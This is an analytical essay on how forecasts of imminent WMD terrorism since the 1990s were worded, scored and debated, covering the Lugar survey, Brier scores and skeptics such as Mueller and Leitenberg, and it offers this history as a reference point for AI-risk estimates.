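# Warnings of imminent WMD terrorism since the 1990s, how they fared, and what they imply for AI risk estimates

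## What counts as WMD terrorism, and when a warning can be scored

WMD terrorism is the use, by a non-state group or an individual, of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon able to kill on a large scale. From the mid-1990s on, officials, commissions and scholars, most of them American, warned that such an attack was probably only a few years away. Other scholars thought the danger was exaggerated. As late as 2018, *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) reported that no non-state actor had ever carried out an unequivocal attack of this kind. The old warnings are now also used as a track record to compare with newer estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence will help someone commit mass murder. That comparison depends on establishing what the forecasters predicted, which is difficult.

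### The material and the death toll

The abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) classifies weapons by what is in them rather than by how many people they kill. Ackerman and Jacome don't count every CBRN weapon as a weapon of mass destruction, although in ordinary speech the term covers all four types. They reserve it for CBRN weapons whose use would cause casualties, social disruption or economic damage beyond that of all but the largest conventional attacks. Only nuclear weapons always meet this test. Whether the other three types meet it depends on the amount used and how it is delivered, and delivery often poses obstacles for terrorist groups beyond those of obtaining the substance or microbe. An attack doesn't have to kill many people to meet the test, since a radiological attack that killed few but ruined a city's economy could qualify.

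Mass killing does not require exotic materials. Schmid (1999), in *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*, pointed to Rwanda, where killers armed mainly with machetes murdered 800,000 people in less than three months in 1994.

People can honestly arrive at very different counts of WMD terrorism, depending on how they define it. A University of Maryland database that Ackerman and Jacome use holds 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use CBRN weapons. Chemical agents figure in 400 of them and nuclear ones in 18. If only cases of mass destruction count, there are none, or a few disputed ones.

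A single event can also count as a hit or a miss depending on how the prediction was worded. On 28 January 2007 a suicide bomber in the Iraqi city of Ramadi blew up a lorry carrying explosives and a tank of chlorine. Sixteen people died, all from the detonation, according to The Trench's *Chlorine*, a 2014 analysis by the chemical-weapons specialist Jean Pascal Zanders. The attack would count as a hit if the prediction was that terrorists would use a chemical weapon. If the prediction was a chemical attack with deaths, the result depends on whether the chemical itself must cause them. The attack would count as a miss if the prediction was mass death from a chemical weapon, because an ordinary lorry bomb typically causes that many blast deaths.

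The Ramadi attack was part of a campaign, and the gap between total deaths and deaths from chlorine is wider across the whole campaign. The review *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* (2025) lists 15 chlorine attacks in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 under chemical terrorism, with 115 people killed and more than 850 injured. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Industrial Chemicals as Weapons* cites a count by UN inspectors of at least 10 attacks and dozens of civilian deaths up to June 2007. Zanders checked the press reports on each attack and found no death he could attribute to the chlorine, though the gas sent many people to hospital. A US military spokesman said at the time that he had heard of an old man and some babies dying from it, but could not confirm this. The attacks therefore killed more than a hundred people, of whom between zero and a handful died from the chlorine. Which figure to use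 when scoring a warning depends on the threshold in the forecast.

### What a warning has to contain

A warning can be scored if it names an event and its threshold, a place, a deadline and a probability, and states any condition it depends on. Few well-known warnings do all of this. The most convenient collection is *Terror predictions* (2012), a list of dated quotations compiled by Mueller, a political scientist and leading skeptic. Because a skeptic picked them, the quotations are better evidence of how people phrased their warnings than of how often warnings in general were wrong. The table sorts some typical wordings, including Clinton's, which comes from Schmid.

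| Wording | Event and place | Deadline | Probability | Fit for scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not if but when" | An attack of no stated size, anywhere | None | Certain | No |
| An attack of any kind "could occur at any time" (James Loy, 2005) | Anything, anywhere | None | Above zero | No |
| "Highly likely" that a group will launch or threaten an attack (Bill Clinton, 1999) | Germ or chemical attack, or the threat of one, on American soil | January 2004 | High, no number | Yes, but a threat is enough |
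| "High probability" that al-Qaeda "will attempt" an attack (John Negroponte, 2003) | Attempt with a nuclear or other WMD, anywhere | April 2005 | High, no number | Only if attempts come to light |
| "More likely than not", on the current path (Graham Allison, 2004) | Nuclear terrorist attack on America | About 2014 | Above 50% | Yes, if the condition held |
| "More likely than not" by 2013, unless the world acts (a US commission, 2008) | Terrorist use of a WMD, anywhere | End of 2013 | Above 50% | Yes, if the condition held |

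"Not if but when" is the safest of these warnings to make, though it sounds like the boldest, because an attack would prove it right but no number of years without one could prove it wrong. Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, also gave no date when he told the Senate in May 2002 that terrorist networks would "inevitably" get weapons of mass destruction from the states they dealt with. Such statements may be sincere and may even help get a budget passed, but they can't be counted as hits or misses in a track record.

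"Will attempt" has a different weakness, which is that almost anything can count as an attempt. If an inquiry about buying chemicals counts, attempts are so common in the Maryland database that the prediction is almost certain to come true. If only a device in position counts, the prediction is close to one of an actual attack. Attempts are also secret, so an outsider who has heard of none cannot conclude that there were none. A forecaster may also expect an attempt to fail, so readers who take "will attempt an attack" to mean "will carry out an attack" are reading more into the prediction than it states.

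Clinton's "launch or threaten" wording is even easier to meet, because a threatening letter containing no harmful substance could have made his warning correct. Schmid notes that hoaxes far outnumber real uses of WMD.

The last two rows are conditional warnings, which hold only if some action is not taken. They are natural for someone who wants to prevent an attack. If nobody takes the action and the deadline passes without an attack, the forecast did badly. If governments do take the action, the forecast lapses and can't be scored. In practice, governments nearly always do something, and the two sides then argue over whether it was enough. Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had already warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism before the decade was out "in the absence of a determined program of action", but that phrase doesn't specify how much action would have counted as determined. The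 dispute would have been much smaller if forecasters had written down beforehand what would release them from their prediction.

### Putting a number on the miss

For forecasts that do carry a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

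Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average score over all her forecasts. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an attack within five years at 70% and another puts it at 10%. If no attack occurs in that time, the first scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the second 0.1² = 0.01. If one does, the first scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the second 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a convenient benchmark for a forecast no better than a coin toss.

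The squaring is there to reward candour. If a forecaster really believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. She cannot improve her expected score by shading her number up to sound alarming or down to sound calm. The leftover term, *q*(1 − *q*), is luck. An analyst who says 70%, and is exactly right about the odds, will still see no attack three times in ten, so a single quiet period does not refute her. It takes a run of forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

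The formula can score verbal warnings only roughly. "More likely than not" means anything above 50%, so if no attack comes, the score lies between 0.25 and 1. The scorer has to choose a probability for "highly likely", and if no attack comes, choosing 70% gives a score of 0.49 while choosing 95% gives 0.90.

The formula also favours skeptics when events are rare. A person who says "practically zero" every year scores very well until the year the event occurs. The formula also gives a false alarm the same weight as an equally large error in the other direction, though a government deciding how well to guard its uranium would not weigh them equally.

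One way to judge whether 70% was a reasonable figure is to start from a base rate, meaning how often that kind of event has happened per year or per attempt. Schmid lists twelve terrorist attacks between 1973 and 1998 that killed a hundred people or more, including the arson at a cinema in Abadan, Iran, that killed 477 and the bombing of an Air India flight that killed 329. That is about one every two years, and the true rate was probably higher because the list is a selection. None of the twelve involved a CBRN weapon. For WMD terrorism, the count of past events is zero or close to it, so the argument is over what to divide by. A count of zero doesn't make the probability zero, but zero in thirty years suggests different odds for the next attempt than zero in 517 recorded cases, and many of those cases may not have aimed at mass death.

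### Why the worry grew

The best-known early warning came from Theodore Taylor, an American physicist who had designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. In 1974 he told the writer John McPhee that it was already "too late to prevent the making of a few bombs", and that "in another ten or fifteen years, it will be too late". He based this on his belief that nuclear fuel was easy to steal and that a small group could do the rest. His forecast has most of the defects of later ones. He gave a rough date, between 1984 and 1989, but no probability, and he did not specify exactly what it would then be too late for. The plainest reading is that people outside governments would be making occasional bombs by the end of the 1980s, and on that reading the forecast failed. Others at the time disagreed with him, including J. Bowyer Bell, a terrorism expert whom Schmid quotes, who held in the same decade that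 no group combined the motive, the skills and the resources for nuclear terrorism.

Three developments brought the idea back in the 1990s. One was the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left nuclear and biological facilities badly guarded and their scientists badly paid. According to figures Schmid reproduces, German authorities recorded 41 cases of nuclear smuggling in 1991 and 267 in 1994. But 85 of the 267 were frauds, and police seized material in only 19, compared with 18 in 1992. The number of cases fell in 1995, which Schmid noted could mean either that controls had improved in Russia and Germany or that smugglers had learned not to get caught.

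In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing about a dozen people. The Center for Counterproliferation Research's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Terrorism* (2002), a US National Defense University survey of the literature from 1998 to 2002, found that nearly every discussion of the subject mentioned the cult. Some writers saw Aum as the first of many, while others drew the opposite lesson because the cult had achieved so little with so much money and talent.

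The third was a change in beliefs about terrorists. For years experts had relied on a saying of the analyst Brian Jenkins, that terrorists want a lot of people watching and not a lot of people dead. By the late 1990s many writers argued that this described the secular left-wing groups of the 1960s to the 1980s but not the "new terrorism" of religious extremists, who accepted martyrdom and cared for no audience but God. The Center for Counterproliferation Research observed that much of this literature rated the threat at the time as lower than the threat five or ten years ahead. That may have been a fair reading of the trend, but it also meant that nobody could check the forecasts for some time.

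### Where the parties divide

Nearly all the writers in the 2002 survey thought it would be extremely hard to deter a group that had acquired a WMD from using it, and most expected such a group to try. They also broadly agreed that terrorists are conservative in their choice of methods, but they disagreed about what comes before use.

Proponents of the "new terrorism" thesis argued that some groups want mass death badly enough to give up bombs and guns that work. Critics replied that even religious groups have political aims, and that the appeal of CBRN weapons may be the fear they cause.

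Authors also disagreed about whether such a group could succeed if it tried. Some thought a few million dollars and commercially available equipment would be enough for a rudimentary biological programme. Skeptics pointed again to Aum, which had assets of around a billion dollars, trained scientists and years of little attention from the police, and still largely failed. Much of this dispute is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and working with others who can do it, and that written instructions don't fully convey. If such skill is the main obstacle, wider access to information changes little, but if it is a minor one, the danger grows as manuals and trained graduates become more common. Authors also disagreed about whether a state would ever supply a terrorist group with weapons or experts, which would spare the group from having to develop the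 skill itself.

Decades without the predicted catastrophe raise two more questions. One is whether governments prevented it or it was never close. The other is how much its absence should lower estimates of future risk, since even a serious threat can go a long time without causing a catastrophe.

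## The case that an attack was likely soon

Five months after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, Survey of Arab Affairs' *Non-Conventional Terrorism* (1995) reported that many scholars of terrorism thought it "only a matter of time" before other groups did the same. Their view rested on more than that one attack. To kill on a large scale with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, a group needs the will, the material and the skill. Without all three it can't carry out an attack, which could explain why such attacks were rare in earlier decades.

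The people who issued the warnings thought all three obstacles were shrinking at once. If the three chances are roughly independent, the chance of an attack is their product, so doubling each one makes an attack eight times as likely. Anyone who believed in all three trends had good reason to expect the future to differ from the past. The Center for Counterproliferation Research found that writers who expected mass-casualty attacks regarded forecasts based mainly on past experience as flawed and possibly dangerous.

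### Groups with less reason to hold back

In *Postmodern Terrorism* (1996), the historian Walter Laqueur gave one of the fullest accounts of why terrorists' intent was changing. He began with their reasons for avoiding weapons of mass destruction. Guns and bombs usually served their purposes. A mass poisoning would bring terrible publicity, put off supporters and perhaps kill the group's own friends and relatives, and there was little heroism in spreading anthrax. A state that had helped would also risk severe retaliation.

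Laqueur accepted that these reasons would restrain most groups, but he thought a group close to defeat might try anything. Some apocalyptic sects also wanted to hasten the end of the world, and he thought such movements were gaining influence as the year 2000 approached. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, held apocalyptic beliefs. Most of their preachers did not advocate violence, but the movements had money, and intelligence services had largely ignored them. He also expected terrorism to pass from organised movements to individuals and very small groups, who have no supporters to offend and are harder to detect. His example was the Unabomber, who sent parcel bombs for nearly two decades and apparently worked alone.

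He concluded that most terrorist groups would probably not use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, "but some almost certainly will". This is a strong form of the argument because it requires only one such group, even if the typical terrorist doesn't change. However, the prediction has no deadline, and part of the argument should have weakened with time. If the end of the millennium drew people to doomsday sects, their appeal should have declined after 2000.

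By then al-Qaeda had replaced the doomsday cult as the main example. Brookings (2016) traces jihadist interest in weapons of mass destruction back to the early 1990s, when al-Qaeda was based in Sudan. After the bombing of two American embassies in Africa in August 1998, *Center Spotlights Terrorism*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, an international security research institute, reported new evidence that Osama bin Laden had been trying to buy a nuclear weapon. After September 2001, few people doubted that al-Qaeda would kill as many people as it could.

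Mueller reproduces several of the specific claims that American officials then made about the group's weapons. In February 2003 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate that bin Laden had "a sophisticated biological weapons capability". A month later Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, said there were many signs that al-Qaeda's planning included chemical, biological or radiological materials. Al-Qaeda's own threats were less specific, and none of those Mueller lists names a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. In 2004, for example, its American spokesman Adam Gadahn promised casualties "too many to count". Such threats are better evidence that al-Qaeda wanted to kill many people than that it had chosen a particular weapon.

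### Material for sale and knowledge for free

Eleven days after the April 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, Graham Allison argued in *Must We Wait for the Nuclear Morning After?* (1995) that the bombers' explosives, not moral scruples, had limited the death toll there and in the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. He wrote that a crude nuclear bomb in the same van would have devastated three square miles.

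Allison thought the technical limit was loosening every month because of events in Russia. The former Soviet Union had left behind more than 30,000 nuclear weapons and enough uranium and plutonium for another 100,000. The state that guarded them was collapsing, and its people had to fend for themselves among organised criminals. He cited a seizure in Slovakia of what he put at 80 pounds of uranium-235, and the American purchase the previous November of enough highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan for about 20 weapons. Allison reasonably inferred that these cases were the visible part of a growing flow, but a government ended up with the material in both, so they don't show how much had reached anyone else.

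Three years later Richard Falkenrath, Robert Newman and Bradley Thayer published a book-length version of the case. According to the Belfer Center's *America's Achilles' Heel*, they argued that analysts had neglected covert attack, which is hard to deter or prevent, and that a growing range of hostile states and groups could obtain suitable weapons. The biological-weapons specialist Raymond Zilinskas reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Countering Terrorism* and listed the four American weaknesses it identified:

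- The government had no coherent strategy and no agency in charge of one.
- The intelligence services dated from the Cold War and were poorly suited to finding small weapons programmes.
- Police, firefighters and medical crews were not ready for such an attack.
- Russia was not guarding its nuclear material well.

Only the Russian material makes it easier to get a weapon. The other three would make an attack harder to detect or more harmful, but they are little evidence of whether anyone could mount one. AFIO's *America's Achilles Heel*, a short review from an association of former intelligence officers, quotes the book's view that most potential attackers "lack the resources, knowledge, and skill" to take full advantage of these openings. The book is therefore stronger evidence of a growing danger than of an imminent one.

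The Belfer Center's *Catastrophic Terrorism*, another 1998 report, put more weight on knowledge. In it, Harvard scholar Ashton Carter, former CIA director John Deutch and former White House official Philip Zelikow argued that new technology had made biological weapons at least as deadly as nuclear ones, and that technology in general was becoming easier to obtain. They also thought that American superiority on the battlefield pushed enemies towards unconventional methods.

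Biological knowledge is harder to control than loose uranium. The supply of uranium is finite, and a government can in principle find it, guard it or buy it. Knowledge of biology spreads through hospitals, universities and companies for good reasons, and nobody can take it back. Allison told Congress in 2009 that governments could prevent nuclear terrorism but could only manage bioterrorism.

### Why modest odds seemed enough

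Laqueur did not expect most attempts to succeed. He guessed that 99 out of 100 attempts at "superviolence" would fail, but thought the one success could do more damage than anything terrorists had done before. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Under Laqueur's guess, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 50% after 69. Someone who accepted that guess and thought a successful attack more likely than not within ten years would have to expect about seven serious attempts a year. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, seven in the whole decade would be enough. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the success rate, which is why so much of the argument concerned Russian uranium. A group that could buy the material would skip what many experts considered the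 hardest step. Matthew Bunn, also of Harvard, later built a fuller model of this kind.

Many advocates of prevention could make their case without claiming that an attack was likely. Allison priced his programme for securing Russia's weapons at $30 billion, or $1 million per weapon, with the United States paying a third. If a nuclear explosion in Manhattan would do $1 trillion of damage, the programme would need to lower the chance of one by three percentage points to justify its full cost, or by one point to justify the American share. Someone who put the risk at 5% could therefore support the programme, provided that it removed most of the risk.

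So the case for spending money and the forecast of an attack can be judged separately. The $30 billion may have been well spent even if no bomb goes off, and wide agreement that Russia should guard its uranium better is little evidence of whether the chance of a bomb was 5% or 50%.

### What the forecasters committed themselves to

Some warnings came with a date or a probability. The table gives the event each forecaster named.

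| Forecaster and date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Allison, April 1995 | "Acts of nuclear terrorism against American targets" | End of the 1990s | "Every reason to anticipate" | No "determined program of action" |
| Bill Clinton, as Richard Clarke reported in October 2000 | Chemical or biological attack in the United States, of any size | Within ten years, so October 2010 at the latest | 100% | None |
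| John Negroponte, April 2003 | Attempt by al-Qaeda with a nuclear or other WMD, anywhere | April 2005 | "High probability" | None |
| Graham Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack on America | About 2014 | Above 50% | "On the current path" |
| William Perry, August 2004 | Nuclear terrorist strike, place not stated | 2010 | 50% | Implied: governments keep failing to take preventive steps |
| Richard Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or other means | 2017 | 87% | None reported |
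| WMD Commission, December 2008 | Use of a WMD in a terrorist attack, anywhere | End of 2013 | Above 50% | Unless the world acts decisively and with greater urgency |
| Dick Cheney, February 2009 | Attempt at a catastrophic nuclear or biological attack | "Coming years" | "High probability" of an attempt | Success depends on whether Bush-era policies continue |

Some of these statements are better sourced than others. Allison's 1995 article is available in full, and he quoted the commission's prediction when he testified about it. The wordings for Negroponte, Cheney and Allison's 2004 book come from Mueller's list. Clinton's and Perry's statements are further removed from the speaker. Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism under Clinton, recounted the president's on a television programme, and Nicholas Kristof reported that of Perry, a former secretary of defense, in a newspaper column.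 Garwin's figure comes from an article by Mueller, which Econlib (2011) excerpts.

Clarke's version of Clinton's warning is stronger than the one Clinton gave in 1999, which a mere threat would have fulfilled and which stopped short of certainty. Clinton may have said both things on different occasions, but only the milder version came from him directly.

Some forecasters who warned of an attack unless the government did more also said whether they expected it to act. Allison ended his 1995 article by asking whether his programme would happen, and answered that it was possible but not likely. Since he also predicted that nuclear terrorism would follow if the government did not do enough, his forecast was close to unconditional. Perry was almost as gloomy about the chances of action. According to Kristof, he said that a catastrophe was preventable but "we're not doing the things that could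 prevent it".

Governments responded to some extent. According to figures Zilinskas cites, American spending on unclassified counterterrorism programmes rose from $5.6 billion in 1996 to $7.6 billion in 1999. But he thought no one could measure how well such programmes worked until an attack tested them.

The WMD Commission's forecast carried the most official weight. Congress created the commission in 2007 on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. Its nine members, drawn from both parties, had 180 days to complete their work, and their findings were unanimous. Allison, one of the nine, explained in the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* that most members had some background in the subject but were not experts, and that they and their staff had talked to more than 250 experts.

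Allison gave the committee several reasons for forecasting an attack within five years. North Korea had gone from two nuclear bombs to ten, Iran from no uranium centrifuges to 5,000, and Pakistan had tripled its arsenal while becoming "extremely fragile". Al-Qaeda had regrouped, reopened training camps and recruited new lieutenants. Biotechnology was giving more and more people the means to kill on a large scale. But the state weapons programs made a terrorist attack more likely only if a state might lose control of a weapon or give one away. The forecast therefore relied on an assumption about how likely that was, which the figures for bombs and centrifuges don't show.

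Allison also narrowed the prediction slightly. The commission wrote "a weapon of mass destruction", but he presented its sentence as the answer to a question about a successful nuclear or biological attack. A large chemical attack would fit the commission's wording but not Allison's.

Because the deadlines differ, the forecasts are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly risk of

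1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

If "more likely than not" is taken at its minimum of 50%, Allison's 2004 forecast implies an annual probability of 6.7%. Perry's implies about 11%, the commission's about 13% and Garwin's more than 18%. The commission's number is higher than Allison's partly because it covers more weapons and the whole world. Garwin's covers more than terrorism, since an explosion by "other means" could be an attack by a state.

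Many other warnings sounded equally grave but were less precise. Michael Scheuer, a former CIA officer who had written about bin Laden, said in November 2004 that an al-Qaeda attack in the United States with a nuclear weapon or a radiological device was "pretty close to being inevitable". A month later four foreign-policy figures, including the former senators Warren Rudman and Gary Hart, wrote that there was "little doubt" al-Qaeda intended to detonate a weapon of mass destruction on American soil and could do it. In 2006 Eliza Manningham-Buller, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, suggested that future threats would include chemicals, bacteria, radioactive materials and "even nuclear technology". A newspaper reported in 2008 that she had often said al-Qaeda would in all likelihood soon set off a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material, in a Western capital.

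Readers can easily see more agreement in such statements than there is. In early 2005 the journalist Steve Coll asked about 60 nuclear weapons scientists and terrorism specialists at a Los Alamos conference how many thought the chance of a nuclear bomb attack on American soil over the next several decades was negligible, "say, less than 5 percent". Three or four raised their hands. The others may have been as worried as Allison or much less, since a 5% chance over thirty years is less than 0.2% a year, nearly forty times lower than his figure.

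### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made the best attempt to quantify expert opinion. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questionnaires to 132 specialists and got 85 back (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). He chose people whose opinions he respected, sought views from both left and right, and invited several dozen foreigners. He left out officials then serving in the administration, though some respondents took government jobs after replying. He published the respondents' names without linking them to their answers, and cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

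The questions defined an attack differently, which affects how to read the results. His nuclear question covered "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", so an attack by a state counted. The other three covered only attacks by terrorists. The biological and chemical questions required "numerous fatalities", without giving a number, and the radiological one required a dirty bomb "that affects a major portion of a city", but no deaths.

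| Attack | Five years: mean | Five years: median | Ten years: mean | Ten years: median | Replies (five / ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by anyone | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% | 82 / 79 |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% | 83 / 79 |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% | 83 / 80 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% | 83 / 82 |

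The means are mostly higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Four respondents put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack at 100%, and their answers account for five of the 29.2 points in the mean. Of 82 respondents, 32 put the five-year nuclear risk at 5% or less. For a chemical attack over ten years, three said zero and three said 100%. Oddly, the median for a chemical attack is 15% over both five and ten years. Either respondents near the median saw almost no extra risk in the second five years, or one of the two figures is wrong.

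The typical respondent was worried, but far less so than Allison or Perry. A 20% chance over ten years is about 2.2% a year, a third of the minimum implied by Allison's 2004 forecast. The survey question was also much broader, since it covered the whole world and included attacks by governments. Sixty-seven of 85 respondents said that if a nuclear attack came within ten years, terrorists were more likely than a government to be behind it. Someone who gave the median answer and agreed with that majority put the risk of nuclear terrorism anywhere in the world at roughly 10% to 20% over the decade.

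Lugar's own summary was more dramatic. He wrote that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. He noted that the four risks are not independent, so that nobody can simply compound them by formula, but he didn't explain how he had reached the combined figures. They are very close to what that formula gives if one applies it to the medians anyway:

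1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 0.48 over five years,

1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.67 over ten years.

If the risks rise and fall together, because the same groups and the same lax security contribute to all of them, the combined risk is lower. In the extreme case, it is no higher than the largest single risk, which is 25% over five years and 40% over ten. Much of the total also comes from the dirty bomb. Without it, the same calculation gives 31% over five years and 46% over ten. The claim that experts thought an attack with a weapon of mass destruction more likely than not within ten years depends on counting dirty bombs, which might kill few people, and on treating the four risks as independent.

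The experts who expected an attack also disagreed about the weapon. The respondents rated a dirty bomb most likely. Laqueur had considered biological weapons the deadliest but thought a biological attack was the kind terrorists were least likely to attempt. The Center for Counterproliferation Research found that the literature from 1998 to 2002 most often ranked biological terrorism as the most pressing threat. Allison and Perry worried most about nuclear bombs.

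The survey's forecasts of how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons can also help in judging the panel. The median respondent expected two more within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending to stop the spread of such weapons, 66 said that their own country spent too little, and none said that it spent too much.

### How many separate opinions there were

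Allison's forecasts, the Lugar survey and the commission's report are not fully independent of one another. Allison was one of the 85 people who answered Lugar's survey, and he sat on the commission. He told Congress that the commission's report "endorses and extends" the main argument of his 2004 book.

The overlap goes beyond him. In 1995 he directed Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs. Falkenrath later served as executive director of the Belfer Center, and Deutch sat on its board. Falkenrath and Carter both answered Lugar's survey. So did Sam Nunn, the former senator who had worked with Lugar on the American programme to secure Soviet weapons, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director. Lugar, Nunn and Woolsey had all praised the book by Falkenrath and his co-authors. The overlap was not complete, since Perry and Garwin don't appear among Lugar's respondents.

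There is nothing improper in this. Specialists in a small field usually know each other, and people who share good evidence should reach similar conclusions. But if they have misread the evidence, they are likely to have misread it in the same way. Statisticians express this as an effective number of opinions. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* forecasters reduces error only as much as averaging

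*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 85 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five people. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. Lugar's published results don't allow anyone to work out the real correlation, but even a modest one means that 85 replies carry much less weight than the number suggests. The same applies to the table of predictions, where scoring Allison's 2004 forecast and the commission's as two independent results would count some of the same reasoning twice.

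## The case that the threat was overblown, and the replies

The leading skeptics were a small circle too. They cited one another and argued from the same few cases as the people they criticised, but they gave different reasons for their doubts. Some thought terrorists had little reason to want weapons of mass destruction, others thought terrorists could not make or deliver them, and Mueller thought both. New facts can disprove one of these arguments without affecting the other, which is roughly what happened in September 2001.

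### Weapons that already work

In *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism* (2000), the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman accepted that religious extremists and loose networks had joined the older kinds of terrorist group, but he found the newcomers' methods just as conservative. They kept to guns and bombs because they preferred a modest but reliable success to a complicated plan that might fail altogether. RAND, an American research institute, had recorded more than 9,000 incidents of international terrorism since 1968, of which fewer than 100 showed any sign that the terrorists had even plotted to use CBRN weapons.

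Hoffman also doubted that groups escalate step by step until they reach such weapons. In June 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, were short of imported arms and released chlorine at a besieged army camp. No soldier died, the garrison held out, and some of the gas apparently drifted back over the attackers. The Tigers later rebuilt their conventional arsenal and gave up gas instead of moving on to bigger chemical weapons. They may have feared losing the support of other Tamils, or simply decided that gas worked badly.

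Brian Jenkins told Congress in October 1999, in testimony that Hoffman quotes, that terrorists and criminals had quickly copied earlier inventions such as airline hijacking, political kidnapping and tampering with consumer goods, but that nobody had copied Aum in the more than four years since the Tokyo attack. He expected chemical and biological attacks to remain rare and not to become "the truck bomb of the next decade". That forecast held up fairly well, although insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, and Islamic State later used crude chemical weapons dozens of times. Peter Bergen, a journalist and historian of al-Qaeda, concluded in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal, that terrorists' chemical weapons had rarely proved lethal.

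At the same hearing another analyst, John Parachini, criticised the method behind the warnings. He thought officials relied too much on worst-case scenarios built around the country's vulnerabilities, and gave too little weight to technical difficulty and to terrorists' motives and past behaviour.

Laqueur's point that a single unusual group would be enough partly answers these arguments, and it grew stronger after September 2001. According to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *Chemical Biological Radiological Nuclear terrorism*, it was no longer speculation that terrorists would knowingly kill thousands. That is true, but the hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people without any CBRN weapon, so their attack also showed that a group bent on mass killing can do without one.

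Bergen compares two smaller attacks. The FBI held Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 with guns in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

### How hard al-Qaeda tried

Mueller's case concerned nuclear weapons, and al-Qaeda in particular. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he called the evidence that the group wanted a nuclear bomb, or had made any progress towards one, "remarkably skimpy, if not completely negligible". He reviewed that evidence the following year in "Calming Our Nuclear Jitters", an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

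The 9/11 Commission concluded that al-Qaeda spent at least ten years trying to get nuclear weapons. According to Mueller, the commission's only substantial support for this was a story about an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993. The story apparently came from a single defector, who had left al-Qaeda after it caught him stealing $110,000. The man who had supposedly bought the uranium denied that it happened. Two Pakistani nuclear scientists did meet bin Laden in August 2001, but Pakistani intelligence officers described the talks as academic, and the scientists knew how to process nuclear material, not how to design a bomb. After the Taliban fell, American specialists examined papers from Afghanistan and found no credible sign that al-Qaeda had obtained the material for a weapon.

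The most concrete evidence comes from the Norwegian researcher Anne Stenersen, whose work Mueller draws on. She reported that a computer al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan in 2001 held plans to spend $2,000 to $4,000 on research into weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical work. She thought the leadership had probably considered unconventional weapons, but she found little evidence that it ever gave them priority over ordinary attacks.

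One computer may not hold all of an organisation's accounts, and a group may spend little because it has only just begun. Still, the budget is better evidence of al-Qaeda's priorities than bin Laden's speeches, because he could make threats without spending anything on research. The fruitless search of the papers is also some evidence, since the Americans had every reason to look hard. But none of this shows what al-Qaeda would have done if someone had offered it real uranium, which was Allison's main worry.

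### The skill that biological weapons demand

Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher, made a similar case about biological weapons. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018), he attributed the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda to the lack of a strain of anthrax that could cause disease and of staff competent to do the work. The man al-Qaeda put in charge of its biological programme had a bachelor's degree and some experience of testing blood and urine as an army medical technician. If Leitenberg is right, Tenet was badly wrong when he told the Senate in 2003 that bin Laden had a sophisticated biological capability.

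Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley took the argument further in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied state programmes as well as Aum, and argued that money, materials and published instructions were not enough without experienced people working together for years under competent managers. She also argued that the secrecy a terrorist group needs hinders such teamwork.

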